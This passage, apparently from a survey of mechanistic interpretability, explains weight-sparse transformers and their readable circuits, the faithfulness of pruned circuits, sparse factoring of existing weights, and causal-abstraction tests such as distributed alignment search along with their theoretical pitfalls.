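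A later experiment on the same model is stronger evidence for the labels. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), Bushnaq tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English. Rescaling one subcomponent, whose label mentioned only German, reduced the model's German predictions to chance with little damage to English, using as few as four German training tokens. LoRAs needed 32 tokens to achieve a similar result.

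The training objective didn't cover other languages. LoRAs often damaged French and Spanish, and so did rescaling 16 subcomponents, most of which had labels about foreign text in general. Rescaling the single subcomponent barely affected French and Spanish, as its label would suggest, but it damaged Italian, so the label was incomplete. The four-token figure also excludes the German text already used for the decomposition. Bushnaq didn't compare the edit with one based on SAE features, which might also have spared the other languages.

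## Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has so few connections that people can read a graph directly from the weights. The methods described so far instead look for parts that make an existing network's computation readable.

An edge in this graph is a single nonzero weight, which is the same on every prompt. There are four kinds of node:

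- a neuron
- an attention channel, which is one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector
- a residual read, which is one coordinate of the residual stream as a block receives it
- a residual write, which is one coordinate of what a block adds to the stream

The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges: one neuron, the coordinate it reads and the coordinate it writes to.

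In a sparse model, coordinates of the residual stream can serve as nodes, although they have no special meaning in an ordinary transformer. The limit on nonzero weights makes these coordinates special, because rotating the stream would fill the model's matrices with nonzero weights. Spreading a concept over several coordinates also takes more nonzero weights, so training favors keeping each concept in one coordinate.

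### Training and pruning

The models have roughly the same architecture as GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start with a dense model and reduce the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each type of node.

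To find circuits, researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, it has to decide whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.

For each task, they learn a mask with one number τᵢ per node. If τᵢ is positive, the node runs normally. Otherwise, its average over the training data replaces its value. They choose the τs to minimise

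task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

Switching a node on or off is a sudden step with no useful gradient, so the researchers use the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and token position. They then adjust the number of nodes to reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The averages come from general code, not the task's prompts. This makes the test harder than the one for the indirect-object circuit, where the averages contained what all the sentences had in common. On these models, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than choosing the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

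### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. The embeddings of the opening quotes write to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read them. One is positive on both kinds of quote. The other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
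4. The head copies the quote type to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

For example, if the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and 19 other tokens have a score of 0, the quote gets more than 95% of the attention.

Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Fixing the query at one value on all training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

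The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find this circuit from the weights alone. Outside the task, only some of the nodes respond to a single concept.

### Counting brackets

In a harder task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested one with "]]". Opening brackets write to three coordinates of the residual stream, and a value channel in layer 2 adds these up. Because the head with this channel attends about equally to all tokens so far, it outputs the average number of opening brackets per token. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head raises the logit of "]]". Otherwise, the head attends to a built-in sink and writes almost nothing.

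This method should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

Gao and colleagues tested this on the full, unpruned model, and it did close long nested lists with a single bracket. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. These are among the best tests of any circuit in this field, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

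The diagram of this circuit shows only seven nodes and four edges. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes to make up for them. The omitted parts include 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections in total. The circuit for tracking a variable's type is less clear, and the researchers describe their explanation of it as partial. In their account, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

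### Circuit size and cost

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, because ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

However, Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges, which favours sparse models because each node has fewer edges to count. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) deleted most of the weights of vision transformers after training, and its results depended on the measure used. In one model, circuits became 3.1 to 8.7 times smaller when counted in weights. But circuits in the pruned models contained slightly more of the attention heads and MLP units than circuits in the dense models. Deleting weights from a finished model therefore doesn't seem to simplify its computation, and the benefit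 of sparsity may depend on training the model with few weights.

Sparse training makes the model worse at predicting text, and the fewer nonzero weights it has, the smaller its circuits and the worse its predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

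Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. Better software could reduce the gap, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but one the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

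One can also limit the number of active neurons rather than the number of weights. The model in *Sparse Transformer* has 8,192 neurons per layer and uses only eight of them at each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons recovered 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12 neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons recovered 95% of the probability of "eat", and removing them left 20% of it. Each of these circuits explains only one prompt, though, and the weights between the neurons are still dense.

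### When the pruned circuit isn't the model's

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, circuits in the sparse models had fewer nodes than those in the dense model. On another task, this was true for two of the three sparse models. The sparse models' circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that pruning had produced mechanisms the full model doesn't use.

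One task was to continue sentences like "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". Drori made the task nonsensical by changing the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, while the original task needed about 10.

In a circuit for the real task, the attention head attends equally to all tokens, although in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit still works because its value channels are active almost only on names. Other nodes respond to different inputs after pruning. For example, one responds to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

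The clearest problem appeared with sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by using the gender of the first name or reversing the gender of the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, so they must have used the second name. The full model gets 81% of such sentences right.

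Part of the explanation may be that the model rescales the residual stream before reading it. Removing most nodes shrinks the stream, and rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. Holding the scaling factors at their original values led to much larger circuits. It also improved results on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. The problem could be less severe in the original experiments, which replaced nodes with their averages, whereas Drori replaced them with zero. Using averages might have given Drori more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit is also better supported than any of Drori's, since predictions based on it held in the full model. Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing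 each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes in training. Pruning against an adversary, as the VPD team did, might also help here.

### Explaining single weights

If sparse training separates a model's mechanisms, we should be able to explain individual weights without pruning the model for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights from MLP layers. They removed one weight at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

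A good description should account for nearly all of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight only where the function is true has to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it everywhere else at most 25%. The function also can't be true at more than half of all positions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then checked each description on ten new samples of text. It held up for these shares of the nonzero weights:

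| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of the weights' descriptions distinguish between one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so describing individual weights can give more detail than labeling the whole neuron.

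The sparse models do much better than the dense ones, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description. This may be partly because the functions can test only nearby tokens, not properties such as whether a word refers to a person. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Bridges to dense models

People mostly want to understand dense models, but a sparse model could solve the same tasks in a different way. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Each attention and MLP block is preceded by a bridge, with an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts it back.

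Besides predicting text, training has three goals:

- The converted activations should be close to the other model's actual activations.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model continues from the converted activations, the predictions should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model continues.

A change to one node of the sparse model then corresponds to a change in the dense model:

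change in the dense stream = strength × (new activation − old activation) × the node's decoder vector

For instance, changing a node from 2 to −2 at full strength adds −4 times its decoder vector.

The researchers tested how changing two nodes in a sparse model affected a dense model, using four-layer models. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type node to the value it would have for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The other node represents whether a line should end in a colon, as it should after "while True" but not after "return True". Changing this node also had the expected effect on the dense model, but the effect was weaker.

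These results show that the dense model represents the quote type along roughly the direction the bridge found, but not that it computes or uses the quote type through the same neurons and connections as the sparse model. As with transcoders, training rewards the right results whether or not the sparse model computes them in the same way as the dense model.

Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds do. But some tokens are hard for any model, whatever mechanism it uses. Overall performance can be misleading. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit were still there, but the name-mover heads now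 pushed the model away from the right name, and it chose that name only 17.7% of the time. On ordinary text, this model still did better than one with randomly chosen attention heads removed.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes avoiding the inefficiency of sparse models by either extracting sparse circuits from dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which should take less compute than explaining everything a model does.

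### Factoring existing weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in an existing model. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each unit consists of a column of A, which reads, and the matching row of B, which writes. Like VPD's subcomponents, a unit is a rank-one piece of the weights. Its edges are the nonzero entries in its column and row, so a unit that reads from three neurons and writes to two coordinates of the residual stream has five edges.

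To find A and B, Yan and colleagues minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the matrix's inputs h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. They alternate between the two matrices, refitting one while holding the other fixed and keeping only its largest entries.

This takes very little data because there is no second network to train. To replace one MLP output matrix, the methods used these numbers of tokens:

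| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | 16,384 | 2,048 |
| Transcoders | 2 million | 67–134 million |
| A variant of VPD | 4.2 million | 200 million |

All these replacements changed the model's loss by less than 0.002. That is a weak test for the Qwen model, which has 27 billion parameters, since a single matrix probably makes little difference to its predictions. The results are also weak evidence about VPD as its developers use it, because Yan and colleagues changed its objective. The original objective didn't reproduce the matrix well enough, so they trained VPD to match the matrix's output instead. One version of their own method needs no data and minimises the difference between W and AB, but it preserves the model's behaviour less well when the matrices are very sparse.

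### How sparse are the factored circuits?

Yan and colleagues ranked the units by activation times gradient and ablated all but the top ones. On each task, their circuits needed far fewer edges than transcoder circuits to preserve the model's behaviour. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, for example, one circuit had 12,303 edges, compared with 184,320 for the transcoder circuit.

Most of this gap comes from the number of edges per unit. Every feature of that transcoder connects to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 coordinates of the output, for a total of 3,840 edges, so its circuit has only 48 features. The factored units have 768 edges on average in the sparser of the two main settings, so 12,303 edges correspond to about 16 units. The factored circuit is therefore about 15 times smaller in edges but only about three times smaller in units.

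A unit with 768 edges is also much harder to interpret than a neuron in the string-closing circuit. Units average 1,536 edges in the less sparse setting, which Yan and colleagues used for their main comparisons.

Sparse connections seem to add a benefit beyond that of factoring the matrix. As controls, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix exactly into dense pieces, using either singular value decomposition or random directions. Both controls needed more edges than the sparse factorization, although they sometimes did as well when the comparison counted units instead. When the methods replaced a whole MLP layer instead of one matrix, the results were mixed, and transcoders were often competitive.

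The largest test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with factored versions that had about 32% as many nonzero weights. The accumulated errors raised the loss to 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Factoring and fine-tuning took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch. Ablating the factored model's circuits hurt performance on all four tasks, while ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch had little effect or improved performance on two of them.

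This is a large reduction, but the count excludes the text GPT-2 was already trained on. Both models are also far denser than the ones in which Gao and colleagues found readable circuits. Because the fine-tuning trains the model to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, the fine-tuned model may no longer compute things the way GPT-2 does.

There is little evidence so far that people can understand the units. Yan and colleagues had a language model label six units from a Greater-Than circuit, and four of the labels concerned numbers or measurements. Individual units can have large effects. In one attention head, removing a single query unit shifted attention sharply to the first token.

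Two properties of the method may limit how clear the units can get. In the main experiments, a matrix has no more units than its smaller dimension, which is 768 in GPT-2. If the model stores more concepts than that in superposition, some units have to mix them. Many edges also start or end at coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning in GPT-2, so these edges are easy to count but explain little.

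## Variables of a hypothesised algorithm as nodes

The graphs described so far start from parts of a network, and researchers work out afterwards what the parts mean. Researchers can also start with an algorithm they already understand and ask whether the model implements it. The nodes are then the algorithm's variables, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and edges run from each variable to the ones that depend on it. The difficult part is finding out whether anything in the model plays the role of each variable.

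### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute S = a + b and then S + c, start with b + c instead, or add all three in one step. These algorithms always give the same answers, so ordinary testing can't show which one the network uses.

An interchange intervention can. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation at the place where they think S is. They then run it on another input, the base, overwrite the same place with the recorded activation and let the network finish. This is activation patching, except that the algorithm determines in advance what the output should be. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 6, 9, then S is 10 on the source, and the output should change from 6 to 13. Other outputs would suggest that the place holds something else:

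| What the overwritten place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| Only a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final sum | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Perfect matches are rare, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy:

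accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

High accuracy doesn't show that the network has already added a and b, because a place that holds them separately would also give 13. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the measure uses only the algorithm's output and ignores its other variables and its causal graph.

### Distributed alignment search

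Early work looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1, and its hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

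It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, swapping p should make the answer "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer is "true".

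Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation by gradient descent. If P is the projection onto the subspace that is supposed to hold the variable, the swap is

new activation = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers choose the layer, the token position and the number of dimensions.

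In one experiment, a small network received four objects and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities in the first layer with 100% accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step, also solves the task, but DAS never exceeded 55% accuracy when matching it to the network. DAS can therefore distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers.

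Geiger and colleagues also looked inside the subspaces. The one for the first equality contained no separate representation of the first object, which suggests that the network had compared the two objects. They then studied BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found a subspace for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", again with 100% accuracy. However, this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that each encoded the identity of one word. Like the place that holds a and b separately, it held the two things to be compared rather than the result of the comparison.

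Researchers have since used DAS on larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to argue that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### How learned features compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, has a track for finding the variables of proposed algorithms. It compares DAS with swapping SAE features, coordinates of the activation vector or the whole vector. For features and coordinates, the researchers learned a mask that selects which ones to swap. These are some of the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers and with the best layer in brackets:

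| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons. Like Marks and colleagues, they count any coordinate as a neuron, and here the neurons are the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. If anything, this makes the result worse for SAE features. DAS has an advantage over both neurons and SAE features because it uses the algorithm's predictions to learn new directions for each variable, while an SAE's features are the same whichever variable is being studied.

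The benchmark also revisited the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which send information about the repeated name and its position. Assigning the position to three whole heads and the name to one worked to some extent, but using directions within the heads gave smaller errors for both variables.

The carried 1 was much harder to find. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time in the best case, and Gemma 2 2B was at chance. Either these models don't carry, or they represent the carry in a way that no linear subspace captures.

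A later competition tested the second possibility. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that adding a simple nonlinear function to DAS during training raised Llama's average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. It made no difference for the carry (53% compared with 54%). They also warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that aren't in the model.

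### Can every algorithm pass the test?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this warning into a theorem. DAS rotates an activation before the swap and rotates it back afterwards. If one allows any invertible function in place of the rotation, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, with an accuracy of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

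- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most. If each activation identifies its input, the activation after a swap can identify both the base input and the variable's new value. A flexible enough function can compute the algorithm's answer from these and return an activation that makes the network produce it. In the addition example, this function would add S and c itself, so the test would no longer provide evidence about how the network adds.

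Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The paper's experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. When a nonlinear function was used to match the algorithm to the model, accuracy was near 100% even for models with random weights. The function also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. So a good match doesn't even show that the model can do the task the algorithm is supposed to explain.

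One reply is to allow only linear functions, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear functions became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear function was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction assumes that models store variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always.

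A second reply is that a real match should extend to new cases. The nonlinear function failed when the training and test sentences shared no names. The theorem guarantees only that a matching function exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work elsewhere. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the dispute to an old problem in philosophy, where loose definitions of "implementing a computation" threatened to make the idea trivial. They think generalisation and prediction are the most useful way to approach the problem.

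The second reply seems more useful in practice because researchers can test it without first settling how models store variables. They can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that DAS failed on small random networks but began to work on very large ones, even with a rotation.

### False matches with linear functions

Restricting the search to linear functions doesn't rule out false matches either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false matches that combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output.

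A swap in one dimension reads a difference between source and base and writes it into the activation. With a rotation, it reads and writes along the same direction. With other invertible linear functions, the directions r (for reading) and w (for writing) can differ, as long as r · w = 1:

new activation = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Suppose one coordinate is 1 when an addition involves a carry and 0 otherwise, and a second coordinate shifts the answer. With r = (1, 0.1) and w = (0, 10), a difference of 1 in the first coordinate makes the swap change the second by 10. The swap therefore controls the answer even if the network never uses the first coordinate to set the second.

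In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations couldn't reliably control the carry. Adding a linear function of two dimensions made the swaps work much better, but two results suggest that this didn't uncover the missing variable. Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random ones left it at 99.1%. The same method could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, whereas a real carry changes it only by ten.

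The ablation isn't conclusive, since other parts of the model might have compensated. The geometry provides separate evidence. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, whereas for real subject-verb agreement, the directions for singular and plural subjects and verbs could line up.

Makelov and colleagues had described a special case in 2024, where one of the two directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't by itself make an intervention misleading. *Parasite Features* argues that the problem is combining causally unrelated directions, but its definition of "unrelated" is partly informal, so some cases will require judgement. The paper also proves that, under stricter conditions, rotations can produce false matches. High interchange accuracy therefore needs support from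 other evidence, such as the ablation tests researchers use for discovered circuits.

### Testing against a known process

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a language model, so it's hard to say how often these tests mislead. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids part of this problem by training small transformers on data from a known process. The process is always in one of four hidden states. At each step it emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then moves to the next state at random according to a fixed table of probabilities. The data comes in three versions, in which the symbols reveal the state clearly, moderately or barely.

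The proposed graph has the four states as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. To look for it in a two-layer transformer, X sorted the activations at one place into four clusters, matched them to the true states and counted how often the model moved from one cluster to another. The first three columns of numbers give the KL divergence between the true table and the recovered one, so lower is better. The shuffled control uses the same clusters in random order. The last column shows how much more the prediction changes when an activation comes from a different cluster instead of the same one:

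| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled control | Extra effect of a different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the clear case, an untrained model gives almost as good a graph as a trained one because each symbol already contains a lot of information about the state, so recovering the right graph is not evidence that the model has learned it. The moderate case is the best evidence of learning, since the trained model gives a better graph than the untrained one and the clusters also affect its predictions. Replacing the activations with SAE features didn't improve the graph in any of the three cases.

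When the symbols barely reveal the state, the graph is no better than chance, yet the model still predicts almost as well as possible. This makes sense because even an ideal observer could guess the state correctly only 38% of the time. A good predictor should track the probability of each state, which varies continuously. So a graph can accurately describe how the data arose and still misdescribe the model.

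The experiment is easier than a real investigation in some ways, because X gave the method the number of states and used the true labels to match the clusters. It also covers only tiny models and one place in the network.

### Algorithms nobody has proposed

A matched algorithm specifies how each node's value follows from earlier ones, which an attribution graph does not, so researchers can predict what the network should do on a new input or after an untested swap. They also fix the meaning of each node before the experiment, which makes it harder to choose an interpretation afterwards to fit the results.

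The main limitation is that a researcher has to think of the algorithm first. The failed search for the carry didn't show how Llama adds instead. A wrong guess can also pass if the tests are too narrow. For example, the sparse model that closes nested lists averages its opening brackets, but a researcher might have guessed that it counts them. On lists of similar length, the count and the average rise and fall together, so swaps could seem to confirm that guess. Gao and colleagues discovered the averaging by starting from the model's own connections.

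Some researchers are trying to rely less on a single hypothesised algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several candidate algorithms, which helps if a model uses different ones on different inputs, but people still have to supply the candidates. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) aims to find the high-level model without supplied candidates, but its variables would need labels, as neurons and SAE features do.
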